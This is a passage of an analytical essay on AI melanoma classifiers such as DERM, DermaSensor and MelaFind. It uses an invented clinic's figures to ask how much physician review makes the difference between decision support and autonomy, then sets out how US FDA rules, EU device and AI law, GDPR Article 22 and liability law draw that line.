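A clinic that hastily reviews every clearance would call its use of the classifier decision support, but it misses 24 cancers. A clinic that carefully reviews half of them misses 21, even though it discharges thousands of patients whose lesions no physician has seen. Nominal decision support can therefore be less safe than partial autonomy. With a gap of only three cancers, a single year's figures could show the opposite, but the underlying pattern is general. Safety depends on the product of *q* and *c*, so reviewing every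 clearance with a catch rate of 0.2 is no better than reviewing a third of them with a catch rate of 0.6.

The formula also supports the third premise. With a catch rate of 0.6, raising the review share from 98% to 99% prevents an average of 0.18 missed cancers, the same as raising it from 99% to 100%. Under the strict criterion, the label changes from decision making to decision support only at 100%, although that last increase helps patients no more than any other one-point increase.

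### The cost of overturned discharges

Careful review of every clearance finds 18 cancers and overturns about 2,640 discharges, or almost 150 for each cancer. If most of these patients need no further care, the review is worthwhile for a clinic that considers a missed cancer 200 times as bad as a needless appointment, but not for one that considers it 50 times as bad. Some of the patients need treatment for another condition, which makes the review more worthwhile.

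The ratio is sensitive to the classifier's specificity. In its economic model for NICE, the company assumed a specificity of 42% for DERM, based on real-world data. At that specificity, the invented classifier would clear only about 3,980 lesions, and careful review would overturn just under 90 discharges for each cancer it found. But the classifier itself would also flag many more harmless lesions.

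Carefully reviewing half the clearances overturns as many discharges per cancer found as carefully reviewing all of them. So under these assumptions, if any review is worthwhile, the clinic should review every clearance. Partial review makes sense only if there are too few dermatologists to review them all, or if the clinic can choose well which lesions to review.

Hasty review looks worst, with about 440 overturned discharges for each cancer found. The true ratio may be lower, since a hurried dermatologist would probably overturn fewer discharges as well as find fewer cancers.

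### What a single catch rate hides

The calculation assumes that the clinic chooses at random which clearances to review. The clinic could instead review the half with scores closest to the threshold. If that half contained 80% of the missed cancers, careful review would leave about 16 missed instead of 21. Safety depends on the share of the system's errors that the physician sees, which can be much larger than the share of outputs the physician sees.

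A clinic can also choose which results to review by patient group, as NICE advises when it asks for review of every patient with black or brown skin. Skin cancer is so rare in these patients that they would probably account for fewer than three of the invented clinic's 600 cancers. Reviewing only their results would hardly change the clinic's total, even though each of them would have a full review. The clinic's average review share would therefore be a poor guide to how well any particular patient is protected.

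Another assumption is that the catch rate stays the same however many cases the dermatologist reviews. If doubling her caseload halved her catch rate from 0.6 to 0.3, the clinic would miss 21 cancers whether she reviewed half the clearances or all of them.

The formula also counts only the cancers that the classifier cleared. The classifier flags the other 570, but a dermatologist who re-examines these patients may wrongly send some home. If she did so in 2% of cases, the clinic would miss about 11 more cancers, nearly as many as it would still miss after careful review of every clearance.

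Finally, an average catch rate hides differences between cases. Suppose that 15 of the 30 cancers the classifier misses have a telling feature, such as a history of rapid growth, and the dermatologist catches 90% of them. The other 15 look harmless, and she catches 30%. Her overall catch rate is 0.6, and 12 cancers are still missed. The manufacturer then improves the classifier so that it flags the 15 with the telling feature itself. Its sensitivity rises to 97.5%, but the dermatologist's catch rate falls to 0.3, even though she is as careful as before, because only the harmless-looking cancers are left for her to find. Her review now catches four or five cancers instead of 18, and the clinic misses 10 or 11 instead of 12.

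The formula also treats every cancer as equally serious, so a hospital would need to calculate its results for melanoma separately.

### Information, recommendations and agreed decisions

Even when a physician reviews every case, AI systems can do very different amounts of the work. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on a British project, Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation), which compared six models of a consultation.

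| Model | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides with the patient |
| 2 | Recommends a treatment | Accepts or replaces it after talking to the patient |
| 3 | Shows relevant information, such as risk figures | Decides with the patient |
| 4 | Shows information and recommends a treatment | Decides with the patient |
| 5 | Talks to the patient and agrees a decision | Signs it off, or rejects it and sees the patient |
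| 6 | Talks to the patient, then passes on the conversation and a recommendation | Talks to the patient, then decides |

The project tested the models with 21 clinicians, who each held three mock consultations about starting insulin or having a caesarean section. Actors played the patients, and the researchers had written the AI's output in advance.

The clinicians generally preferred Model 3, which gave them information without a recommendation. Some said that the recommendations made complicated questions look black and white, or didn't account for what the patient wanted. Recommendations could also create work, because clinicians who disagreed with one wanted to know how the AI had reached it. Lawton and colleagues advise that AI tools should, for now, provide information instead of recommendations, partly for legal reasons.

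The clinicians' preference is weaker support for this advice than it appears. In each specialty, the AI's recommendation agreed with clinical guidance in one scenario, conflicted with it in another, and oversimplified the patient's condition in the third. Model 3 made no recommendations, so it could not make a bad one. The clinicians may have objected more to the quality of the recommendations than to receiving them.

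Model 5 is the closest of the six to decision making, since a clinician can approve the decision without meeting the patient. But every clinician who received such a case asked to see the patient, so in practice the model worked as decision support. There were probably only about ten of these cases, and the clinicians knew that researchers were studying them. With forty cases to sign off at the end of a long day, some clinicians might have approved a few without seeing the patient.

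An output can also affect a consultation before a clinician has approved anything. One participant, who disagreed with the AI in a Model 6 consultation, said that a patient who arrived already knowing its recommendation could make the job harder, because the clinician would have to backpedal. A dermatologist would have the same difficulty with a patient whose phone has just classified her mole as harmless.

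Lawton and colleagues also describe "algorithmic deference", in which a clinician follows a recommendation against her own judgement, for example to protect herself from blame. She notices that the output is wrong but follows it anyway, whereas in automation bias she may never notice. Both lower the catch rate because the patient goes home with the cancer, but training a dermatologist to recognise more melanomas would only help with errors she doesn't notice.

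A clinic's rules can turn information into a decision. Lawton and colleagues warn hospitals about "de facto recommender systems", such as a diagnostic program whose results feed directly into a protocol that requires a particular action. For example, DERM's label "benign" describes a lesion, but if the hospital's protocol is to discharge every patient whose lesions all receive that label, the labels amount to a decision to discharge the patient.

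Patients may care about these differences too. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes descriptive support, such as highlighting features in an image, from diagnostic support, which also suggests a diagnosis. In the first experiment, 489 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor. On a scale from 1 to 7, their trust in her medical decisions averaged 5.37 when she had descriptive support and 5.00 when she had diagnostic support. They were about equally willing to follow her advice in both cases. The difference in trust is modest, and it doesn't show which kind of support is safer.

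### Four scales of autonomy

In 1978, the engineers Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts and ignores the human. In between, the computer suggests one option (level 4), carries it out if the human approves (level 5), carries it out unless the human vetoes it in time (level 6), or acts and then informs the human (level 7).

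In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added that a system can have a different level of automation at each of four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For a mole, these stages are taking the photograph, scoring it, choosing between discharge and an appointment, and sending the letter. DEXI automates much of the analysis but leaves the choice to the dermatologist.

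*Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence* (Bitterman, Aerts and Mak, 2020) adapted the levels of automation used for self-driving cars to medical AI. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists the five resulting levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. A system's level depends on who is responsible for monitoring and responding, whether a clinician is available as a backup, and the range of settings the system works in. A fully automated system could work in any medical setting, but Bitterman and colleagues did not expect such a system to be safe in the near term.

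The American Medical Association (AMA) bases its billing classes more on what the machine produces. Assistive AI detects clinically relevant data without analysing it or drawing conclusions, according to the AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI*. Augmentative AI analyses or measures data to produce a clinically meaningful result, such as a risk score, for a physician to interpret. Autonomous AI draws conclusions itself, and the AMA's *Appendix S*, as printed in the 2025 codes, divides it into three levels. At level I, a physician must act before anything happens. At level II, the AI starts a diagnosis or treatment but alerts the physician or gives her a chance to override it. At level III, the AI starts treatment or other management, and the physician must take the initiative to contest it.

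The table applies the definitions to lesions that three melanoma systems have cleared or scored as low risk. The scales' designers did not classify these products, so some placements are open to dispute.

| System and use | Sheridan and Verplank's level | Bitterman and colleagues' level | AMA class | Shared CAIRE model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEXI, where a dermatologist weighs the score | 1 for the choice of action | Data presentation or decision support | Augmentative | 3 |
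| DermaSensor, where a GP reads "Monitor" | 4 | Decision support | Augmentative or autonomous I | 2 |
| DERM with a second read | 5 | Decision support or conditional automation | Autonomous I | Closest to 2 |
| DERM without a second read | 7 or higher | High automation | Autonomous III | None |

The scales put the four uses in roughly the same order but differ in where autonomy begins. DERM with a second read is decision support under the re-examination criterion but autonomous on the AMA's scale, because the program reaches a conclusion by itself. If the hospital sent the discharge letter after 48 hours unless the dermatologist objected, the use would move up to AMA level II and to Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 with no change to the software.

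DermaSensor's place on the continuum depends on its result. "Monitor" comes without a score and fits Model 2, while "Investigate Further" comes with one and is closer to Model 4. DEXI also moves from information towards recommendation if a clinic adopts 3.0 as a firm cut-off for biopsy.

Sheridan and Verplank's scale and the re-examination criterion differ more on phone apps. A user who receives a low-risk result still decides whether to see a doctor, so on the scale the app only suggests an option. Under the criterion, using the app is decision making, because the criterion refers to a physician and the scale to any human operator.

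Simpler scales are hard to apply to DERM. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on European data protection law, distinguishes assisting AI from partial and full automation, and gives a skin cancer classifier as an example of assisting AI. In partial automation, the system makes the decision but asks for human input in certain cases. DERM without a second read fits this description when the service is considered as a whole, but when it clears a patient, that decision is fully automated.

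*When Doctors and AI Interact* questions whether any medical program is autonomous, because its instructions depend on the many people who helped define them. This is true of the program's development, but DERM's engineers never saw this patient's mole, and their work does not provide a second check if DERM wrongly clears it.

The most important thing all four scales omit is how often a review catches an error. A clinic whose dermatologist carefully reviews every clearance and misses 12 cancers has the same position on each scale as one whose dermatologist hurries and misses 24. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens discuss complacency and reliability, but as factors in choosing a level of automation, not as part of the level itself.

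### Objections to the continuum

A vague boundary still leaves clear cases. There is no exact width at which a mole becomes large, but a 2 mm mole is small and a 20 mm mole is large. Similarly, a clinic uses its classifier for decision support if a dermatologist examines every patient in person, and for decision making if it sends letters nobody has checked. The two terms therefore have meaning, but many real arrangements fall between the clear cases, including DERM with review for only some patients.

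Small steps can also add up to a large change. Funer and Wiesing quote Char and colleagues' concern that AI may reach a point "where a quantitative difference in autonomy becomes a qualitative problem". Suppose the invented clinic starts with careful review of every clearance and cuts the share it reviews by ten percentage points each year. Each cut adds about two missed cancers a year, which might not alarm anyone. After ten years, the clinic reviews no clearances and misses 18 more cancers a year than at the start. A clinic that expects this drift could decide beforehand how much review it is willing to give up.

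At one end of the range is a plain matter of fact: if no physician opened the photograph of a particular mole, the case was not reviewed. A patient may reasonably want to know that, whatever the clinic's average results. But if a physician did open the photograph, she may still not have re-examined the case well enough to notice a melanoma, and a computer log can't establish whether she did.

A hospital could add old photographs of confirmed melanomas to the reviewer's queue, labelled benign, and count how many she catches. She may look harder than usual if she expects test cases. The melanomas would also need to resemble those the hospital's system misses, because obvious ones would make her catch rate look too high.

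The strongest objection to the idea of a continuum is that several dimensions do not make one line. Suppose a dermatologist at one clinic reviews every clearance from a photograph and catches 40% of the missed cancers. At a second clinic, a dermatologist reviews half the clearances in person and catches 70% of the missed cancers among them. The first clinic covers more patients, but the second gives its reviewer more evidence. The six respects do not determine which clinic is closer to decision support. With the invented clinic's caseload, 18 cancers would still be missed after photograph review and about 20 after in-person review, so photograph review is slightly safer. But if reviewers at both clinics overturned 40% of the clearances they checked, the first clinic would overturn twice as many.

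The dimensions can also affect one another. In their second experiment, with 570 people, Schaffernak and colleagues varied both the type of AI output and when the doctor saw it. Diagnostic support again earned less trust than descriptive support when the doctor looked at the medical images and the AI's output together, but the difference disappeared when she assessed the images herself first. A scale that scored the type of output and the order of judgement separately and then added the scores would miss this effect.

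Uses of AI form a continuum only in a loose sense. They differ by degrees in several ways, and they form a single line only after someone chooses a measure, such as the number of cancers missed. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review of robots in clinical care, recommends reporting autonomy on four dimensions: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow proceeds without human input, and who holds authority. It recommends this because a single label can hide important differences.

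Medical practice still needs categories, because a billing clerk has to enter a code and a patient has to know what she is consenting to. This objection is also valid, but it doesn't conflict with the argument. Categories can divide a continuum, just as a threshold of three points on the GP's checklist separates urgent referrals from the rest. The difficulty is choosing the dividing line and keeping it clear. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* explains that the CPT editorial panel revised the definitions in May 2026, after more than four years of applications, to make the three classes more distinct. The panel kept the classes, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Other fields have used finer divisions. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, also from 2026, separates programs that only mark features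 on an X-ray from programs that recommend a treatment for the dentist to approve.

For a melanoma service, a useful category would need a minimum standard for the review. A hospital could call its use of DERM "decision support" only if dermatologists re-examined every clearance and caught at least half of the melanomas that the hospital planted in their queue. If they caught fewer, the hospital would have to improve the review or tell patients that the system's clearances are largely unchecked.

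## Where the law draws the line

Lawmakers also have to divide this continuum into categories. In the United States, some software is not regulated as a medical device if a professional can check the basis for its recommendations. In the European Union, a device's class depends mainly on how much harm a wrong decision could do, while the test in data protection law is whether a person took a real part in the decision. None of the main American or European rules classifies systems by how many of their errors a physician catches.

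### Software that a professional can check

The US Congress drew its line in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed some software from the legal definition of a medical device. Such software does not need the FDA's permission before it goes on sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, lists four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

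1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a measuring instrument.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as patient records, clinical studies or guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
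4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The exemption also does not cover software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of devices, or some software used in blood transfusion. The health secretary can withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

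The requirement of independent review resembles re-examination but is weaker. The professional, who can be a nurse, a pharmacist or a technologist, must be able to check the basis of the recommendation but does not have to examine the patient again. The software stays exempt even if she never checks that basis.

A melanoma classifier fails the first condition, however carefully a dermatologist reviews its output. The FDA counts dermatological photographs as medical images. It also counts pictures taken for other reasons, such as a holiday photo of a mole, if software analyses them for a medical purpose. The agency's examples of regulated devices include a program that maps the structure of a skin lesion and identifies it as benign or malignant, and another that analyses an image of an abnormality and ranks the possible diagnoses.

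The result is a little odd, because a dermatologist can check a classifier's output by looking at the mole, whereas a recommendation based on a dozen clinical studies might take her hours to check. Regulators can also treat a program more leniently if it works from a written description instead of an image. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, but it does intend to regulate software that also analyses the scan. Dermtrainer ranks skin diseases from findings that a GP types in. By the same reasoning, it might escape regulation in the United States if its makers explained the ranking well enough, even though a wrong ranking could do as much harm as a classifier's error.

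### The guidance of 2022 and its revision

The FDA issued its earlier guidance on 28 September 2022, according to *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, a summary by the law firm Katten. In it, the FDA held that software went beyond supporting a professional if it gave a risk score for a particular disease or a single specific recommendation. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, objected that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

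The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. It still considers software that gives a single specific diagnosis or treatment to be outside the exemption, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, it does not intend to enforce them for a program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will still regulate the program if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours, because the agency considers that professionals facing urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under such pressure.

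Lawyers differ on how much has changed. Katten promises "broader innovation" in its headline, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. The revision changes nothing for melanoma classifiers, because Congress wrote the exclusion of image analysis into the statute. The new leniency is only a policy, so a program that gives a single recommendation may still legally be a device, and the FDA could enforce the rules again.

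Literature search software has a much stronger case for exemption. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that matches a patient's information to peer-reviewed papers, provided that the professional can review the basis of any recommendation. Two other FDA examples, both programs that rank treatments using a database of clinical studies, show what this review requires. The program for cancer drugs is exempt because it explains how the studies were selected, provides the full reports and identifies the studies closest to the patient's case. The program for depression is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. A clinical answer engine that recommends a treatment and cites a few papers could be classified either way.

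These requirements help a physician check what a program shows her, but they do less to help her notice what it leaves out. The FDA recommends that the inputs behind a recommendation "do not omit material information", and an account of how the studies were selected might reveal a gap. But if the only relevant paper on melanoma recurrence ranked 40th and the program left it out, the program could still describe its method accurately, link to every paper it cites and appear to qualify for the exemption.

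The exemption also applies only to software for professionals. A program that gives recommendations to patients is a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products.

### DermaSensor and MelaFind

American law divides devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, class II devices must also meet special controls written for their type, and class III devices normally need premarket approval, the most demanding review. DermaSensor and MelaFind are now both in class II.

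| | DermaSensor | MelaFind |
|---|---|---|
| Legal history | Class II since January 2024 | Class III from 2011, class II since April 2026 |
| Intended user | A physician who is not a dermatologist | A physician trained in skin cancer, such as a dermatologist |
| Intended lesions | Those the physician already finds suspicious, in patients aged 40 or over | Those the physician already finds suspicious |
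| Outside the intended use | Screening, or diagnosis by the device alone | Screening, triage, or diagnosis by the device alone |

The FDA classified DermaSensor in response to the company's request for a new device category. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced by Innolitics, calls this type of product a "second-read device" because the physician assesses the lesion before the device does. This is the reverse of a second read of DERM's output, which follows the device's assessment. The summary also advises that for patients with darker skin (Fitzpatrick types 4 to 6), the decision to refer a suspicious pigmented lesion should rest mainly on clinical concern, because there are fewer data on melanoma in these patients.

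*General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, moved MelaFind to class II with effect from 24 April 2026. It also covers Nevisense, which measures the skin's electrical impedance. Unlike MelaFind, Nevisense was still on the market in 2024, according to *Learnings from the First AI-enabled Skin Cancer Device*. The change matters most for new products, because a manufacturer can now seek clearance by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The FDA accepts that such devices may analyse dermoscopic images.

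In 2022, most members of the FDA's advisory panel disagreed that there was enough information to write adequate special controls. The FDA went ahead anyway, partly because these devices only add to a physician's own assessment, and it considered them riskier when used without a physician. A physician's involvement therefore helped justify lighter regulation of these devices, although it cannot make an image classifier exempt.

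In return, manufacturers must show that physicians classify lesions more accurately with the device than without it. The device alone must also detect at least 90% of the lesions most likely to spread, unless the manufacturer can justify a lower figure. Testing physicians with the device is valuable because it measures the result of their review instead of assuming that review works. But a device could pass this test because physicians accepted its correct outputs, even if they caught few of its errors.

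The FDA treats overreliance on such a device as improper use, so a clinic that let the output alone decide a patient's care would be using the device outside its intended purpose. DERM's autonomous discharge pathway would not fit this category, because the FDA says it would need more data before allowing screening or triage. When the FDA issued the order, it had not authorised any phone or web app for laypeople to assess skin lesions.

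### Rule 11 and DERM's Class III mark

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm that could follow from a wrong decision. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

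Read literally, Rule 11 would put every melanoma classifier in class III, since a missed melanoma can kill. This would apply even if a dermatologist reviewed the output, because the rule covers information that other people use to make decisions. Under less strict guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, the class also depends on how much the software contributes to the decision. A program that only informs a decision can be in class IIa even when the patient's condition is critical, while one that makes the diagnosis would be in class III.

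Skin Analytics announced in *DERM makes medical history as world's first autonomous skin cancer detection system* that DERM has a Class III mark covering its use without a clinician's review. Class III also includes pacemakers, and it could include a melanoma classifier whose outputs a dermatologist always reviews, so the class itself does not authorize use without review. DERM may be used that way because its certificate covers that intended purpose.

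A notified body, an independent organisation that assesses higher-risk devices, checks whether a product meets the regulation's requirements for safety, performance and clinical evidence. Those requirements do not include outperforming a dermatologist. The company's founder, Neil Daly, therefore overstated what the mark means when he said that regulators had determined for the first time that AI could match or exceed specialist doctors.

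A literature search program might not count as a medical device in Europe. Khan and Saeed (2026) explain in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that software counts as a device only if it has a medical purpose, benefits individual patients and does more than store or transmit data. A dermatologist's general question about psoriasis drugs and melanoma would not normally make the search program a device. But if she pastes in a patient's record and the program warns against a particular drug, the program is much more likely to count as one.

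In *SNITEM and Philips France* (C-329/16), the EU's Court of Justice held that software which uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device. The FDA lists alerts about drug interactions and contraindications as exempt. The same program could therefore be regulated as a medical device in France but exempt in the United States.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

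The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include products, such as medical devices, that need an independent assessment under other EU laws. Since devices in class IIa and above generally need this assessment, an AI melanoma classifier is high-risk whether or not a dermatologist reviews its output. Other systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as assessing emergency calls.

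A system on that list can be exempt if it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. This exemption does not apply to a melanoma classifier, even if it only supports a doctor's decision, because the classifier is high-risk as a medical device, not because of the list. A literature search tool that is neither a medical device nor on the list is not high-risk, but its provider may still have to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

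Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 14 does not explicitly require a physician to look at every output, and it allows the oversight to vary with the system's risks, autonomy and context. How far the Act restricts autonomous use is open to argument. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) interprets it as preventing clinical decision support systems from working fully autonomously.

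A hospital could therefore argue that it oversees DERM by auditing the cases DERM discharges and suspending it if too many prove to be cancer. That is a plausible reading, but such oversight would come too late to stop any particular patient from being sent home with a melanoma.

The EU has postponed these duties through its Digital Omnibus on AI, so the question is not urgent. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the deadlines to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Annex III list and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Khan and Saeed add that the European Commission may limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the duties for melanoma software could still change. The AI Act does not govern the use of DERM in English hospitals.

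### Declared purpose or actual influence

European device law starts from the manufacturer's declared purpose, so a company can describe its software as advisory even if most users follow the advice. In *Artificial intelligence in melanoma diagnosis*, Zoellick, Drexler and Drexler quote the marketing for a mole app, which presents it as a way for users to photograph, track and understand their moles and as "not intended to perform diagnosis". A user may still skip a GP appointment because of such an app, despite its stated purpose.

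Khan and Saeed set out two ways of deciding when decision support software is a medical device. The formalist interpretation is based only on the software's declared purpose, while the functional interpretation also includes its actual capacity to influence decisions about individual patients. They favour the functional interpretation because clinicians often rely on scores and recommendations even when they formally make the decision themselves. The experiments on automation bias, such as Micocci and colleagues' study of GPs, support their argument.

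The main argument for the formalist interpretation is that a manufacturer needs to know which rules apply before it sells a product. The same classifier may have little influence on an experienced dermatologist and a great deal on a tired GP, and it would be impractical for the software to count as a medical device in one clinic but not in the next.

Khan and Saeed partly answer this objection by limiting their test to software that acts on an individual patient's data and whose influence is reasonably foreseeable in the intended setting. A program that reorders a radiologist's worklist based on signs of possible disease could count as a device, but a dashboard of a department's total workload would not. Foreseeable influence is still harder to establish than what the instructions say, though a manufacturer could measure it by testing how often typical users follow wrong advice.

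This functional interpretation is a proposal, not settled law. By Khan and Saeed's own account, intended purpose remained the decisive criterion in *SNITEM*. The dispute matters little for most melanoma classifiers, because their makers declare a medical purpose. It matters more for wellness apps and for answer engines whose terms of use rule out diagnosis. A similar problem arises in American law, because the Cures Act exemption depends on the software's intended use. The FDA has responded by considering automation bias when it judges whether a professional can really review a recommendation.

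### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to distinguishing decision support from decision making. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are narrower for health data. The patient must have given explicit consent, or the processing must be necessary for a substantial public interest under the law. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

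If a system like DERM sends a patient home and no physician reviews the case, the discharge is automated, and losing a place on an urgent cancer pathway is arguably a significant effect. If a dermatologist re-examines the case and makes the decision, Article 22 would not normally apply. European data protection authorities have advised that the human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture. A clinic whose dermatologist signed forty clearances without opening them would therefore probably still fall under Article 22.

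In December 2023, the Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the score, and it maintained that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice was concerned that people would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

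By analogy, a melanoma score could count as a decision if dermatologists almost always followed it, even if a dermatologist signed every discharge. This would bring data protection law close to Khan and Saeed's functional interpretation of device law, since the score's actual influence would matter more than the formal division of work. It would also give clinics a reason to record how often reviewers disagree with the system. DERM's second readers overturned about 40% of its discharges, so they evidently did not draw strongly on them. A very low rate would be weaker evidence that reviewers relied on the system, since reviewers who judged each case independently would also rarely disagree with an excellent one.

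But the judgment was about credit, and whether it extends to medicine is not settled. A hospital that runs the classifier itself is responsible for both the score and the decision, so the patient is less likely to face the gap in legal protection that worried the Court. A dermatologist can also examine the mole, whereas a bank may know little about a borrower beyond the score.

An ordinary literature search makes no decision about a particular person, so Article 22 does not apply to it, even if a missing paper leads to the wrong treatment. The analogy with SCHUFA becomes plausible only if an answer engine receives the patient's data and recommends a treatment, and physicians nearly always follow its recommendations.

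The judgment does not bind English courts, because it came after the United Kingdom left the EU. Parliament has also rewritten Article 22 for the UK. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This wording is close to the idea of re-examination, though it does not require the human to be a physician.

### Who answers for a missed melanoma

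Device law is meant to prevent harm, while liability law determines who must compensate a harmed patient. Giorgetti and colleagues explain that medical liability usually depends on fault. The patient has to show that a professional fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused the harm. Causation can be difficult to prove in melanoma cases because an earlier diagnosis might not have changed the outcome.

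If a dermatologist re-examines a cleared mole and misses a melanoma, a court would apply the ordinary test and ask what a competent dermatologist would have done in her position. She might not be liable if most of her colleagues would also have thought the mole harmless. She would have a much weaker defence if she had signed the clearance without opening the photograph. In England, the claim would usually be against the NHS trust that employs her. Zoellick and colleagues, writing about Germany, also state that doctors are legally responsible for their decisions.

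If no clinician reviews the AI's decision, there may be no clinician to blame when it is wrong. In a commentary on DERM's Class III mark, Dan Morris of the law firm Bevan Brittan (2025) argues that it would be unjust to hold individual clinicians responsible for decisions they no longer take part in. He expects patients' disputes to be with healthcare providers and AI developers instead. He cites no court decision to support this prediction, but it fits existing legal principles, since a hospital can be at fault for running an unsafe service, for example by letting staff photograph lesions that DERM cannot assess or by ignoring signs that the system is missing more cancers.

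A patient could also sue the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. The patient does not have to prove negligence, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although courts can presume these in some cases. A missed melanoma does not automatically prove a defect, because a system advertised as having 95% sensitivity is expected to miss about one melanoma in twenty. The patient would have a stronger case if the system performed worse than advertised or missed a kind of melanoma that it should have recognised.

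Hospitals could eventually be sued for not using AI. Morris suggests a patient might argue that an AI system would have found their cancer sooner. In his view, a court would have to consider how many hospitals use the system, what professional bodies recommend, how likely and serious the harm is, and what the system costs. Zoellick and colleagues suggest that once medical guidelines recommend AI, a doctor who does not use it could be committing malpractice unless the patient has agreed to go without it.

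However, the figures Morris quotes only weakly support such a duty. He reports that DERM is 99.8% accurate at ruling out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. If these are negative predictive values, they do not show whether DERM misses fewer cancers than dermatologists do.

A physician who uses a literature search still treats the patient herself, so she is the person most likely to be blamed. If she missed a relevant paper that ranked 40th in the results, a court would probably ask whether a competent colleague would have searched further. An answer engine's terms of use may include a warning not to rely on it for diagnosis, which would make it harder for her to shift the blame to the company.

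### Reviewers who take the blame

Keeping a physician in the process may protect the clinic and the manufacturer more than the patient. Giorgetti and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" from Elish and Hwang for a person who takes the blame for a machine's mistakes. They imagine a clinic that introduces a highly accurate system and asks physicians only to check its outputs. Because checking is quicker than a full assessment, the clinic gives each physician more patients. The physicians then have so little time that most simply accept the system's recommendations. When the system makes a mistake, the physician who approved the output is held responsible, although the clinic designed the work and the manufacturer built the system.

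The way regulators describe devices could make this worse. If a device is only meant to assist physicians, its manufacturer can argue that anyone who relied on it alone was misusing it. The FDA's order for MelaFind's device class supports that argument because it lists overreliance as a form of improper use. But the order also requires the manufacturer to test whether the intended users can use the device correctly and to explain the risks of misinterpreting its output.

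One reply to the charge is that fault-based liability already protects physicians from blame for errors they could not have caught. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, most of the errors that dermatologists failed to correct were ones they had made before seeing the system's advice. A reviewer has a good defence if most competent dermatologists would make the same mistake, but she is more exposed to liability if she gives up a correct answer because of the system's advice. This defence may be weaker in practice, because by the time of a trial everyone knows that the mole was a melanoma, and the photograph may look more suspicious than it did when she reviewed it.

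Several parties can share liability. Giorgetti and colleagues accept this but worry that the physician's share will be larger than her part in the decision. In England, the reviewer has some financial protection because the NHS trust normally pays, but a claim can still damage her reputation and lead to a professional investigation.

Removing the physician would also remove the person who absorbs liability for the system's errors, which might push hospitals and manufacturers to make the system safer. But the cancers that the system misses and she catches would then go undetected. If physician review catches as many of DERM's missed cancers as NICE's assessors estimate, that would be a serious harm to accept for a fairer distribution of blame.

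Giorgetti and colleagues would rather make oversight effective, through training and enough time to evaluate each output. Time probably matters more, since training did not prevent physicians in the Pakistani trial from following errors planted in ChatGPT's output. A lack of time is also easier to prove in court, because the AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs, and Khan and Saeed recommend that in medicine these include timestamps and overrides. A log showing that a dermatologist spent two seconds on a melanoma is evidence against her, and also against the hospital if it shows that the hospital had given her 400 cases to review that afternoon.
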